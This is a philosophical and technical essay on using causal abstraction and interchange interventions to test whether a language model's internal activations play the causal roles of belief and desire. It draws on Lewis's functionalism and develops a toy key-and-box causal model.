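# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as a test of whether a network's internal states occupy folk-psychological roles

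## Folk roles, their occupants and the inside of a language model

Analytic functionalism is the view that words such as "belief", "desire" and "pain" name whatever states play certain causal roles, and that ordinary people already know what those roles are. For example, everyone knows that seeing rain tends to make a person believe it is raining, and that this belief tends to make someone who wants to stay dry take an umbrella. Philosophers call this common knowledge about the mind folk psychology. It doesn't mention neurons, so on this view a machine could have beliefs and desires if something inside it had the right causes and effects.

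Causal abstraction is a mathematical account, from computer science, of when a complicated system, such as an artificial neural network, carries out a simpler causal process. In the accompanying experiment, called an interchange intervention, researchers copy part of the network's internal state from one run into another and check whether the output changes as it should if the network carries out the simpler process. Together, the account and the experiment offer a way to test whether anything inside a network plays the role of a belief or a desire.

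### The detective's story

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), explained functional definition with a murder mystery. A detective tells the household that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. He says, among other things, that X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X then met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe. The listeners have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, and the detective doesn't explain them. They know about the three only what he says they did.

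Suppose the listeners now learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. They must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. This follows from what they know, so they don't need to assume it for the sake of a simpler account of the evening.

Lewis drew a small vocabulary from this case. "X", "Y" and "Z" are theoretical terms, names that a theory introduces. All the other words in the story ("attic", "lead pipe", "because") are old terms, which the listeners understood beforehand. Write the whole theory as one long sentence, T[t], where t stands for the list of theoretical terms. Replace each theoretical term with a variable and the result is a formula, T[x]. Any list of things that makes the formula true is a realization of the theory. Put "there exist" in front of the formula and the result is the Ramsey sentence, after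 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

∃x T[x]

In the detective's case, the Ramsey sentence reads: there are three people such that one was Body's partner in Uganda, another set a bomb in the attic, and so on. The detective would lose very little by telling the story this way, because any conclusion that follows from the original and is stated only in old terms also follows from the Ramsey sentence.

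Lewis thought that the detective had implied something slightly stronger, namely that exactly one trio fits: ∃!x T[x], a unique realization. If Green, White and Scarlet turned out to fit the story as well, "X" would name nobody, because a role with two occupants has no such thing as *the* occupant. Lewis compared the name in that case to "the moon of Mars", a planet with two moons, and compared a name from a story that fits nobody to "the moon of Venus". The definition of the theoretical terms is therefore:

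t = the one x such that T[x]

Suppose the detective got one detail wrong, and Y really went to the attic at 11:37. Strictly, the story is true of no one, but it would be silly to deny that Y is Peacock. Lewis called this a near-realization, and held that the names refer to the members of the nearest realization, so long as there is a single nearest one and it is near enough. He expected this to be the usual situation in science, where theories are often close to the truth but rarely exactly right. He offered no measure of nearness, and remarked only that the notion is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". Anyone who applies the idea to a neural network therefore has to supply a measure and defend it.

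### Folk psychology as the story

Lewis proposed to treat folk psychology as if it were the detective's theory. He would collect the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and behavior cause one another, keep only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows, and join them into one sentence. The names of mental states are the theoretical terms in that sentence, and the words for stimuli and responses are among the old terms. Lewis called the story that a prehistoric genius introduced mental words this way a myth, but a good one if the words mean what they would have meant had it been true.

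The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses a deliberately crude theory of pain as an example. In this theory, bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to get out of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. Replacing the mental terms with variables gives the Ramsey sentence: there are states x, y, z and w such that bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w as well as wincing or moaning.

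The example sentence also doesn't distinguish y, z and w. If some assignment of internal states makes the sentence true, swapping the states assigned to the belief and the anxiety also makes it true, so the sentence can't have a unique realization. A usable folk theory needs enough clauses to give each state its own role. A theory with too few clauses would also apply to too many systems. The philosopher Ned Block worried that a set of platitudes might be so undemanding that the economy of Bolivia would satisfy it. Some functionalists respond by taking the roles from scientific psychology instead. This position, called psychofunctionalism, risks denying mental states to creatures whose psychology is only broadly similar to ours.

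Some of the platitudes may be false, so Lewis replaced the single long conjunction with the looser claim that most of them hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* illustrates this with a theory of three claims, at least two of which must be true: (p1 ∧ p2) ∨ (p1 ∧ p3) ∨ (p2 ∧ p3). In a real theory some platitudes matter more than others, so counting them isn't enough.

Three more of Lewis's points bear on what an experimenter should look for:

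- There are as many possible beliefs as there are propositions, but Lewis counted belief as one state that relates a person to a proposition, much as temperature relates an object to a number. The search is for one kind of state that can take many contents, and not for a separate occupant for each belief.
- The mental terms stand or fall together. If nothing in a system comes close to realizing the theory as a whole, none of its terms names anything there, and a state that resembles belief in a few respects doesn't get the name on its own.
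- The occupants may differ from one species to another, or from one person to another. A network doesn't have to contain anything like a human neural state.

### The identity argument and its two readings

From all this Lewis got a short argument that mental states are brain states:

1. Mental state M is whatever occupies causal role R. (That is what the word for M means.)
2. Neural state N is what occupies R. (Physiologists find this out.)
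3. So M is N.

The test studied here would supply the premise about N for a network. It would replace the neural state with a pattern of activity inside a language model, and physiology with an experiment. *Against Coercion* (2026) states the same conditional for AI, that if a system's internal states are functionally identical to human beliefs and desires, then it has beliefs and desires. The experiments test only whether the "if" clause is true. No experiment can support the premise about meaning, and someone who thinks that belief also requires conscious feeling will reject that premise whatever the network contains.

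Lewis also distinguished two findings that could complete the argument. The first is that certain states realize the theory, which establishes the identity only if we also assume that the theory has just one realization. The second is that those states and no others realize the theory, which establishes the identity by itself. An experiment on a single candidate can establish at most the first. To establish the second, the experimenter also has to look for other candidates in the same network.

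Functionalists disagree about what a mental word names once we know which state occupies the role. Suppose that in humans the stimulation of C-fibers, a kind of nerve fiber, occupies the pain role. Realizer functionalists conclude that pain in humans is C-fiber stimulation. Role functionalists identify pain with a higher-level property, that of being in some state that plays the role. The role version has the advantage that a silicon creature with our functional organization would literally share our pain. A worry about causes favors the realizer version. If a neural event already explains why I wince when I stub my toe, the higher-level property seems causally redundant.

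Lewis held the realizer view and later relativized mental states to kinds of creature. On his account, pain in humans is the state that typically plays the pain role in humans, even in an unusual person for whom that state has very different effects.

Realizer and role functionalists would describe the same experimental result differently. If an experimenter overwrites the pattern that plays a belief's role in a network, a realizer functionalist would say the experimenter has overwritten the belief itself. A role functionalist would say the belief is the network's property of having some pattern that plays that role, a property that two networks with quite different patterns could share.

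### What a language model computes

In some AI systems, the occupants of folk roles are easy to find. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses language agents, programs that add memory and planning to a language model. Its main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where each agent has a file of sentences called its memory stream. The program feeds important entries from this file into a language model, which writes the agent's plans. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and invited every resident. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in the file that states what the agent believes. The programmers gave those sentences their role, and anyone can open the file and read them.

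A language model on its own has no such file, so a candidate belief has to be somewhere in the computation. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns some probability to "mat" and some to "banana". To produce a longer text, the surrounding program picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

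Goldstein and Levinstein describe the steps in between in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is several thousand long in a typical large model. At this point the vector for "cat" carries information only about that word. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at each position with information from that position and earlier ones, so the vector for "sat" can come to carry the information that a cat did the sitting. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

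Training sets a language model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the values that the model computes from the weights for a particular prompt, and they vanish afterwards. Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations of the world among the activations. A test of folk roles also uses the activations, since a belief that comes and goes with what a person has just seen is much more like an activation than a weight.

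Every layer reads from and adds to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the stream to an addressable memory, in which different components store and retrieve information in different subspaces. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of possible vectors, and it needn't line up with individual neurons. So the occupant of a folk role, if there is one, may share all of its neurons with unrelated information.

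A site is a place where an experimenter can read or replace a state, such as one layer at one token position. In models of this kind, influence runs only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. A change at a site can therefore affect only the higher layers at that position and at later positions in the same run. If an experimenter locates the supposed belief at a position before the text has mentioned the relevant fact, we can tell that this is a mistake without running an experiment.

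### Reading a state and overwriting it

Neuroscientists can record from only a small part of a living brain and can intervene on it only crudely. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask the reader to imagine unlimited access, and point out that researchers often have it with artificial networks, where computing power is the only limit. A network performs a series of arithmetic operations on stored numbers, and a researcher can stop it at any point, print the numbers, change them and let the calculation continue. The same prompt gives the same activations every time, apart from trivial rounding differences, because chance normally enters only when the surrounding program picks a token. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) contrasts networks with weather and brains in this respect, and concludes that researchers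 can hold claims about a network's structure to a much stricter standard of experimental refutation.

Access to a model's internals doesn't by itself explain them, because one can list every multiplication in the model and still not know whether any of them has to do with a belief.

Finding information about a fact in the activations is also not enough to show that a state occupies a folk role. Researchers often train a probe, a separate small classifier that predicts some feature of the input from the activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a folk role has effects as well as causes, and a probe gives evidence only about the causes. Millière and Buckner give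 the example of throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, though the pond makes no use of it. The Othello researchers also edited the activations, and the model's moves changed to suit the altered board, which is evidence about effects.

One way to edit a model's internal state is an interchange intervention, which copies the new state from another run. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs the model on the prompt "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the same sentence about Germany, but replaces one component's activations with those saved from the France run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that matters to the answer. The Germany prompt is called the base input, and the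 France prompt, which supplies the copied state, is called the source input.

The result shows that the component matters, but it is little evidence of which role the component plays, since one that held the finished answer would pass too. An example from the Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* is more discriminating. A network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two, keeps that subtotal in one place, and then adds the third. For 1, 3, 5, the subtotal should be 4 and the answer 9; for 4, 5, 6, they should be 9 and 15. If researchers copy the supposed subtotal from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5, the network should output 9 + 5 = 14, an answer that neither input gives by itself. If the network and the hypothesis agree in this way on all inputs, the researchers conclude that the internal state "plays the same causal role" in the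 network as the subtotal plays in the hypothesis.

### The question and the stages of the test

That phrase could have come from Lewis, but philosophers' work on functional definition developed separately from the theory that *Causal Abstraction* offers as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for intelligible algorithms inside networks. Among the works discussed here, Geiger and colleagues link the two most explicitly. They consider a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. They suggest that a state inside it represents whether one pair matches because the state has the causal relations that a simple algorithm for the task assigns to that variable, an idea they call "functionalist". They take the contents of the inputs and outputs for granted, and they don't claim that causal role is all there is to content. Their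 main text discusses neither Lewis nor Ramsey sentences. Using a folk theory of belief and desire as the algorithm is a further step.

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein take up Jerry Fodor's demand that genuine mental representations cause behavior in ways that match the laws of folk psychology. Much of their evidence that language models meet this demand concerns orderly reasoning about some subject matter, such as Othello boards or modular arithmetic. I doubt that this evidence extends to folk psychology proper, in which a belief and a desire are different states that produce an action only together. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves regard the data on models' dispositions to act as inconclusive. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report a range of opinion on belief and desire in these systems. At one end are those who call the question a category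 error, and at the other are those who think conversation alone settles it, with no need to find internal states that occupy the roles.

The question for the test is this: does some part of the network's internal state have, when an experimenter intervenes on it, the causes and effects that folk psychology gives to a belief or a desire? The work goes in this order:

1. Write the relevant piece of folk psychology as a causal model, with variables for perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions and a rule for each.
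2. Propose a mapping from sites in the network to those variables, from a hunch or from an automated search.
3. Run interchange interventions, and count how often the network's output agrees with the prediction from the folk model.
4. Check that the intervention didn't itself create the effect, and that the mapping isn't so flexible that any network would pass.
5. Look for rival occupants and rival theories, and decide whether an imperfect score still amounts to a near-realization.
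6. Combine the result with the premise about what "belief" and "desire" mean, and see what follows.

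## Writing a folk theory as a causal model

Lewis thought that most platitudes about the mind might fit a single pattern. Someone who is in a certain combination of mental states and receives certain stimuli "tends with so-and-so probability" to enter certain further mental states and produce certain responses. For example, a thirsty person who sees a tap tends to believe that there is water to drink and to walk over to the tap.

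A causal model has almost the same form. Geiger and colleagues define one as a set of variables, each with its possible values, together with a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of its direct causes. The stimuli in Lewis's pattern become input variables, the mental states become intermediate variables, and the responses become output variables. To run the model, the experimenter sets the inputs and applies the rules in order until every variable has a value.

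A model of this kind covers only a fragment of folk psychology. *A Content Theory of Belief* suggests that everyday concepts are so intricate that a detailed account of them might have to be a complex computer program. Even its rough diagram of folk psychology has boxes for perception, beliefs, desires, inferring new beliefs from old ones, forming new desires, and controlling action. A test on a network can use a much smaller theory, as long as the theory distinguishes beliefs from other states.

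### The key and the box

Suppose one box holds a key and another holds a coin. An agent may see where the key is, and if it sees nothing, somebody tells it. Its errand is either to unlock a door or to feed a parking meter. The agent opens one box, and somebody asks it where the key is.

| Variable | Meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| V | Where the agent sees the key: 0 (left), 1 (right) or nothing | Experimenter sets it |
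| H | Where the agent hears that the key is: 0 or 1 | Experimenter sets it |
| E | The errand: 0 (door) or 1 (meter) | Experimenter sets it |
| B | Where the agent believes the key is: 0 or 1 | B = V if the agent saw the key, otherwise B = H |
| D | What the agent wants: 0 (key) or 1 (coin) | D = E |
| A | The box the agent opens: 0 or 1 | A = B XOR D |
| R | The agent's answer to "Where is the key?": 0 or 1 | R = B |

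XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. So an agent that wants the key opens the box where it believes the key is, and an agent that wants the coin opens the other one. If the agent sees nothing, hears that the key is on the right and needs a coin for a meter, then B = 1, D = 1, A = 0 and R = 1. It opens the left box and says the key is in the right one.

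Neither B nor D predicts the action by itself. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, defined belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, people who desire something are disposed to do what would usually bring it about if their beliefs were true. People who believe something are disposed to do what would usually get them what they want if that belief and their other beliefs were true.

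Psychologists already give people problems with this structure. In *Does the right temporo-parietal junction play a role in processing indirect speech*, Boux and Pulvermüller (2023) had adults predict what a person would do, given whether he believed some food was in a red box or a blue one and whether he loved or hated the food.

In Lewis's terms, B and D are the theoretical terms and the other letters are old terms. (That is why the input is an errand. A sentence such as "the agent wants the coin" would already contain the word the theory is supposed to define.) Replacing B and D with variables gives the Ramsey sentence:

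∃x ∃y [x = V if the agent saw the key, otherwise x = H; y = E; A = x XOR y; R = x]

The equal signs stand for causal rules, so it isn't enough that the values happen to match. If someone changes x from outside, A and R have to change with it.

B is a single variable whose values are different contents, in keeping with Lewis's view that belief is one relation to many propositions. He added that the platitudes about belief would contain variables for propositions, such as "for *any* p, someone who sees that p tends to believe that p". The key and the box are one instance of that rule. A state that follows the rules for keys but not for cats or umbrellas would be a strange candidate for belief, so an experimenter should write the same model for many objects and containers and expect the same kind of internal state to play the role of B in all of them.

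### Two routes in and two effects out

If seeing were the only way to learn where the key is, B would always equal V, and any part of the network that stored a copy of what the agent saw would pass as the belief. The route through hearsay prevents this. When the agent hears where the key is but sees nothing, B still has a value, while a record of what the agent saw is empty. A record of what the agent heard is empty when the agent sees where the key is but hears nothing, so only a state that depends on both seeing and hearsay fits the rule.

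A rule must also specify an output for every combination of its inputs, including when an agent sees the key on the left and hears that it is on the right. The rule above gives priority to sight, which distinguishes B from a state that just records the last location anyone mentioned. But this priority is partly the modeler's decision, because common sense doesn't clearly favor sight if somebody may have moved the key since the agent saw it.

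The two effects are there to tell the belief from the desire. Suppose the model had A and no R. Since B XOR D equals D XOR B, a change in either variable switches the box, and on the output side the two states could trade places. The labels on their values would be in doubt as well. An agent that wants the key and believes it is on the right opens the right box, but so does an agent that wants the coin and believes the key is on the left. With R added, every combination has its own pair of responses:

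| B (believes the key is) | D (wants) | A (opens) | R (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left) | 0 (key) | 0 (left) | 0 (left) |
| 0 (left) | 1 (coin) | 1 (right) | 0 (left) |
| 1 (right) | 0 (key) | 1 (right) | 1 (right) |
| 1 (right) | 1 (coin) | 0 (left) | 1 (right) |

Changing the belief should now change both the choice of box and the answer, while changing the desire should change only the choice of box. Changing a state that holds the final decision to open a certain box also doesn't change the answer, so that state can't be mistaken for the belief either.

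By the same standard, the model's account of desire is thin, because D has only one cause and one effect, and a stored copy of the errand would play its role perfectly. A better model would give desire another cause and another effect. *A Content Theory of Belief* includes a mechanism that forms new desires from existing beliefs and desires, so the agent might come to want the key because it wants to leave and believes that the door is locked. The added effect could be the agent's answer when the experimenter asks which object it would rather have. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention another possible effect, that desires influence what an agent pays attention to. Without such additions, passing the test gives more evidence about belief than about desire.

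This bears on Lewis's advice to require only most of the platitudes. Leave the rule for D aside, and the example rests on four: people believe what they see (p1), they believe what others tell them if they saw nothing (p2), they do what they believe will get them what they want (p3), and they say what they believe (p4). "At least three of the four" is a disjunction of conjunctions:

(p1 ∧ p2 ∧ p3) ∨ (p1 ∧ p2 ∧ p4) ∨ (p1 ∧ p3 ∧ p4) ∨ (p2 ∧ p3 ∧ p4)

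A causal model has exactly one rule for each variable, so it can't be a disjunction. The cluster therefore becomes a family of models, and a network satisfies it by implementing any one of them. But the model without p2 admits the stored picture again, and the model without p4 again lets belief and desire trade places. Lewis allowed that some platitudes might be strict requirements instead of members of the cluster, so important that a set of states that violated them wouldn't even be a near-realization. This theory is too small to require only most of its platitudes, so all four should have that status.

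### From realizations to alignments

An alignment map is a function that says which parts of a network's state correspond to which variable, and which patterns there correspond to which values. It does the work of the sentence "X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard". The main ideas in Lewis's account each have a counterpart in the test:

| Lewis's account | The test on a network | In the key-and-box example |
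|---|---|---|
| The theory has a realization (the Ramsey sentence is true) | Some alignment map exists under which the network implements the model | Some internal states follow the rules for B and D |
| The realization is unique | Only one alignment map works | No other pair of states follows the same rules |
| The theory has a near-realization | Under the best alignment map, the network matches the model's predictions often but not always | The agent opens the predicted box after, say, 90% of interventions |
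| Mental terms stand or fall together | One alignment map has to cover all the variables at once | A state that fits B is not yet a belief if nothing fits D |

How near is near enough is a question about scores, and Lewis didn't answer it. The other rows need some qualification too.

The Ramsey sentence is true if any states fill the roles the theory describes, while an experimenter searches only certain sites, using certain kinds of map. Finding an alignment therefore supports the Ramsey sentence, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was too narrow.

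In 1972, Lewis held that a name with two equally good candidates names nothing, but in *Reduction of Mind* (1994) he leaned toward the view that such a name is ambiguous between them. On the later view, two good alignments in one network would make "the belief" ambiguous between two states, but they wouldn't show that the network has no beliefs.

He also warned against counting two occupants where there is one. Suppose two mechanical calculators share a design in which a switch selects the register that stores the amount to carry. If the switch selects register A in one machine and register B in the other, the same occupant plays the carrying role in both: a state of *the register selected by the switch*. Similarly, if the relevant state in a language model sits at the fifth word in one prompt and the ninth in another, the occupant in both may be "the state at the word that names the box".

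The bottom row has a deeper complication, because the key-and-box model assumes that belief and desire are separate states, with B in one place and D in another. Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis often treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit, and quotes a 1986 letter in which Lewis wrote that folk psychology "gives no good guidance" on how a belief system splits into smaller states. An experimenter could instead use a single variable with four values, one for each combination of belief and desire. A network might pass that test and fail the one with separate variables, and the failure wouldn't show that it had no beliefs. But the combined variable loses the most informative prediction in the example, that one can change what the agent wants without changing what it says about the key.

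### Ready-made rules

Experimenters don't have to invent every rule themselves. Psychologists and computer scientists have written formal models of belief and desire for other purposes.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied how people work out what someone else is thinking. In one scenario, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building to the only other parking spot, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck, although none appeared in the scene.

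Their explanation, the Bayesian theory of mind, is that observers have a causal model of the student and run it backward from his actions to his mental states. For a single action, the calculation is:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here S is the situation, P is what the agent perceives, B₀ and B₁ are its beliefs before and after that perception (B covers both), D is its desires and A is its action. The last factor represents the observer's starting assumptions. The other three represent rules of folk psychology: agents perceive what is in their line of sight, update their beliefs rationally on what they perceive, and choose actions that serve their desires efficiently given their beliefs. A test on a network would use the same rules in the forward direction.

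Baker and colleagues hold that three causal roles define belief: percepts and prior beliefs jointly cause beliefs, and beliefs cause actions. The key-and-box model has the same structure, with hearsay in place of prior belief.

Their agents also have degrees of belief, like the agents in the Bayesian models that Lewis thought were approximately true of people. The rule A = B XOR D is a special case of those models. Let p be the agent's probability that the key is in the right box. If the agent wants the key, the right box has an expected value of p and the left box 1 − p, so it opens the right box when p is more than one half. If it wants the coin, the values are swapped. When p can only be 0 or 1, this gives the XOR rule.

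The graded version makes predictions that the simple one can't. Baker and colleagues assume that agents usually take the best action but sometimes slip, with the probability of each action proportional to e raised to β times its expected utility. A higher β means fewer slips. With β = 3, an agent that is certain where the key is opens the better box about 95% of the time. An agent that had no idea where the key was until it heard from someone who is right 80% of the time has p = 0.8 or 0.2. The boxes then differ in expected utility by 0.6, so it opens the better one only about 86% of the time. The graded model therefore predicts more slips after hearsay than after sight, and an experimenter could look for an internal state responsible for the difference.

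Belief-desire-intention models, which go back to work by Bratman in philosophy and by Rao and Georgeff in computer science, add a variable for what the agent has committed itself to doing. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, write one explicitly as a causal model of simulated pedestrians:

d := h_d(π, ε_d),  g := h_g(d, b, ε_g),  τ := h_τ(g, ε_τ)

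A pedestrian's stable preferences π determine its desire d, the kind of place it wants to visit on this trip. That desire and the pedestrian's beliefs b determine its goal g, which determines its path τ. Each ε is an independent random influence. There are 24 places of six kinds, and b lists the places the pedestrian believes are open. If it believes its favorite café is closed, it goes to another place it believes is open.

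The pedestrian model is a good source of rules for what beliefs do, but not for how agents get them, because the simulation assigns beliefs without modelling their causes. Doering and colleagues also gave their neural network dedicated outputs for belief and desire and trained them with labels from the simulation. This built the roles into the network, whereas a test of folk roles should determine whether an ordinary network has developed internal states that fill those roles.

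Adding an intention, I, to the key-and-box model would give I = B XOR D and A = I. Substituting the first rule into the second gives A = B XOR D again, so the shorter model is just as true, but it specifies less about the network's internal states. Adding a variable makes the test harder to pass because the network needs a separate internal state for it, but leaving variables out allows more systems that have nothing like a mind to pass.

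### Tendencies, exceptions and loops

Folk psychology describes tendencies, but the key-and-box rules have no exceptions. One remedy, just described, is to replace a fixed rule with probabilities. Another is to add a hidden random variable N, which is usually 0, and write A = B XOR D XOR N. Either is reasonable for a language model, because it produces a probability for each possible next word.

However, Lewis's word "typically" allows for two kinds of exception, which Elliott distinguishes. A state may occasionally fail to have its normal effects in one individual, or the individual may be exceptional, with states that rarely have their normal effects. To decide which physical state is a certain belief in one person, Lewis would look at what that state normally does in people generally. A neural network has no obvious equivalent of "people generally". The population could be all the runs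 of one trained model, or all the models produced by similar training, and a state might be typical in one group and odd in the other. An experimenter who tests a single model has in effect chosen that model's runs as the population.

Some exceptions have reasons. An agent that wants the key won't open the right box if it thinks the box is booby-trapped, and it won't answer truthfully if it wants to keep the key for itself. People allow for such cases with an unspoken "other things being equal". The experimenter can keep them out of the prompts, leave them to the random variable, or add variables for them. To model lying, for example, the experimenter adds a variable L that is 1 when the agent means to deceive, and sets R = B XOR L.

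*A Content Theory of Belief* raises a difficulty for this last option. The link between believing something and saying it holds only for sincere assertions, and it is hard to explain "sincere" without mentioning belief. Lewis's method can handle this circularity because it defines mental terms as a "package deal", in which several states jointly play one complicated role. The intention to deceive can therefore be another theoretical term in the same Ramsey sentence, but it then needs an occupant too.

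Loops are a more technical problem. What an agent believes affects what it does, which affects what it sees next, which affects what it believes. Geiger and colleagues assume that a model has no loops, and note that one can often unravel a loop by giving each moment its own variables. In the example, B₁ would be the belief after the first observation, B₂ the belief after the second, and so on:

Bₜ = Vₜ if the agent sees the key at step t, otherwise Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁

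Wishful thinking would be an arrow from an earlier desire to a later belief. Ordering the states in time suits language models, where a loop can run only through the text, as each new word becomes part of the next input. But the experimenter has to find a state for every step, and if belief is one kind of state, the same kind of pattern should appear each time.

Some platitudes, such as Lewis's example that toothache is a kind of pain, aren't about causes. If pain and toothache were separate variables, an experimenter could switch on the toothache and switch off the pain, which the platitude rules out. Making toothache one value of a single pain variable prevents this. Lewis also thought that folk psychology limits what people can want for its own sake, so that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Such limits belong in a variable's list of allowed values. Raatikainen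 notes in *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, a critique of Lewis's general method, that some philosophers have extended the method to roles that clearly aren't causal. A causal model can't express those roles as rules, and an intervention can't test them.

### Stimuli and responses for a text model

For a language model, text can stand in for looking into a box and opening one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that the agents in Smallville observe and act through text, and the theories of belief they discuss count verbal behavior as action. So V might be the sentence "You look into the left box and see a key", and A might be the word the model produces after "You open the box on the".

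Lewis offered a way to justify this. He wanted to describe behavior without assuming anything about the mind behind it or assuming a humanoid body. Someone who kicks a ball to a teammate moves so that, if there were a ball in front of them and a teammate some distance away, the ball would end up within the teammate's reach. That description would also be true of a mindless machine that made the same movements in free fall. Similarly, the word "left" counts as opening the left box if it would open that box when a suitable program was connected to the model. The description is more convincing when such a program exists, because without one A and R are just two answers to two questions.

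The interpretation of B also depends on who the agent is. If the prompt reads "Anna looks into the left box", a state that follows the rules for B is the network's record of what Anna believes. Only prompts in which the model itself is the agent can help show whether the model has beliefs, and even then the state might represent the beliefs of a character called "you".

The two responses need two endings to the same story, one about opening a box and one about the key's location. Later words can't affect earlier states, so the network's states are the same in both runs until the endings diverge. A belief located in those shared states can cause both responses, as the model requires. If the network computes the key's location only after it processes the question, the experimenter has to look for a state that appears in different places in the two runs, like the number in the selected register.

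### Who decides which platitudes belong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* distinguishes three things that people call folk psychology: the ability to predict and explain behavior, a theory represented in the brain that may underlie this ability, and the platitudes ordinary people are inclined to endorse. By 1994, Lewis had decided that finding the principles of folk psychology was "no mere matter of gathering platitudes". He compared these principles to the rules of grammar because people can tell whether a particular prediction conforms to them but can't state them systematically.

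If he was right, surveys and armchair reflection aren't enough, and the experiments by Baker and colleagues are a better guide. Baker and colleagues compared their full model with versions that lacked some part of it. A version that could represent only true beliefs couldn't reproduce people's joint judgments about beliefs, desires and perceptions. This is evidence that the possibility of false belief belongs in the folk theory, and a reason to include some false hearsay in the key-and-box prompts.

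The answer may also depend on whose common sense counts. Four-year-olds can usually predict where someone with a false belief will look for an object they want. But Leslie and Polizzi report in *Inhibitory processing in the false belief task* that children of this age do poorly in an otherwise identical task where the person wants to *avoid* the object. *Desires and beliefs* tested harder problems, about what one person thinks another thinks, crossing true and false beliefs with positive and negative desires, and found that children did better when the desire was positive. Leslie and Polizzi explain their result by the mental effort of inhibiting a response, so these children may know the same rules as adults but fail to apply them. Adults are the sensible standard for the XOR rule whether or not this explanation is right, but the rule is less obvious than it looks when written down.

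No principle seems to settle exactly which platitudes define belief and which are merely true of it. Papineau (1996) finds no feature of scientific or everyday thinking that would draw this line. He concludes that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but that this is usually harmless because it doesn't affect what the terms refer to. Experimenters can check whether this holds for a particular network by writing several versions of the folk theory, for example with and without an intention, or with graded and all-or-nothing belief, and running the test with each. If the same internal state is the best candidate for belief every time, the choice of platitudes made no difference. If the best candidate changes between versions, anyone who claims to have found the network's beliefs has to say which version the claim depends on.

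## What it takes for a network to implement a causal model

Anyone who claims that a network implements a folk theory needs a definition of "implements". Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, ask when a model of beliefs, desires and intentions is a faithful abstraction of a model of neurons. The definitions that computer scientists have proposed since 2017 share the idea that a change to the detailed system and the matching change to the simple model should produce matching results. They differ on which changes count and what counts as a match.

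### Runs and interventions

A neural network is a causal model of the kind used for the key and the box. Its variables are its inputs, neurons and outputs, and its weights determine the rule for each neuron. Running a model M gives every variable a value, and Run(M) is the complete list of those values.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. The earlier agent hears that the key is on the right and needs a coin, so B = 1, D = 1, A = 0 and R = 1. If an experimenter fixes B at 0, the other rules still apply, so A = 0 XOR 1 = 1 and R = 0. The agent now opens the right box and says that the key is in the left one. The hearsay variable is still 1, because intervening on a belief changes its effects but not its causes. For an intervention i, M_i is the altered model and Run(M_i) is its run.

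### Exact transformation

Doctors used to think that total cholesterol in the blood was an important cause of heart disease. Some experiments found that diets that raised it led to more disease, and others found the opposite. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) explains the conflict. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart, so "raise total cholesterol" doesn't describe an intervention with a definite result.

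A belief variable could fail in the same way. Suppose a network stored separate records of what the agent saw and what it heard, and only the first record affected which box the agent opened. Then the effect of "changing the belief" would depend on which record the experimenter changed.

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition that rules this out, which they called exact transformation. Their version compares probability distributions. Geiger and colleagues give a version for models without chance:

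τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)), for every allowed low-level intervention i

- L is the low-level model, such as the network, and H is the high-level model, such as the folk theory. (H no longer stands for hearsay.)
- i is an intervention on L, and L_i is the network after that intervention.
- τ (tau) translates a complete state of L into a complete state of H.
- ω (omega) translates an intervention on L into an intervention on H.

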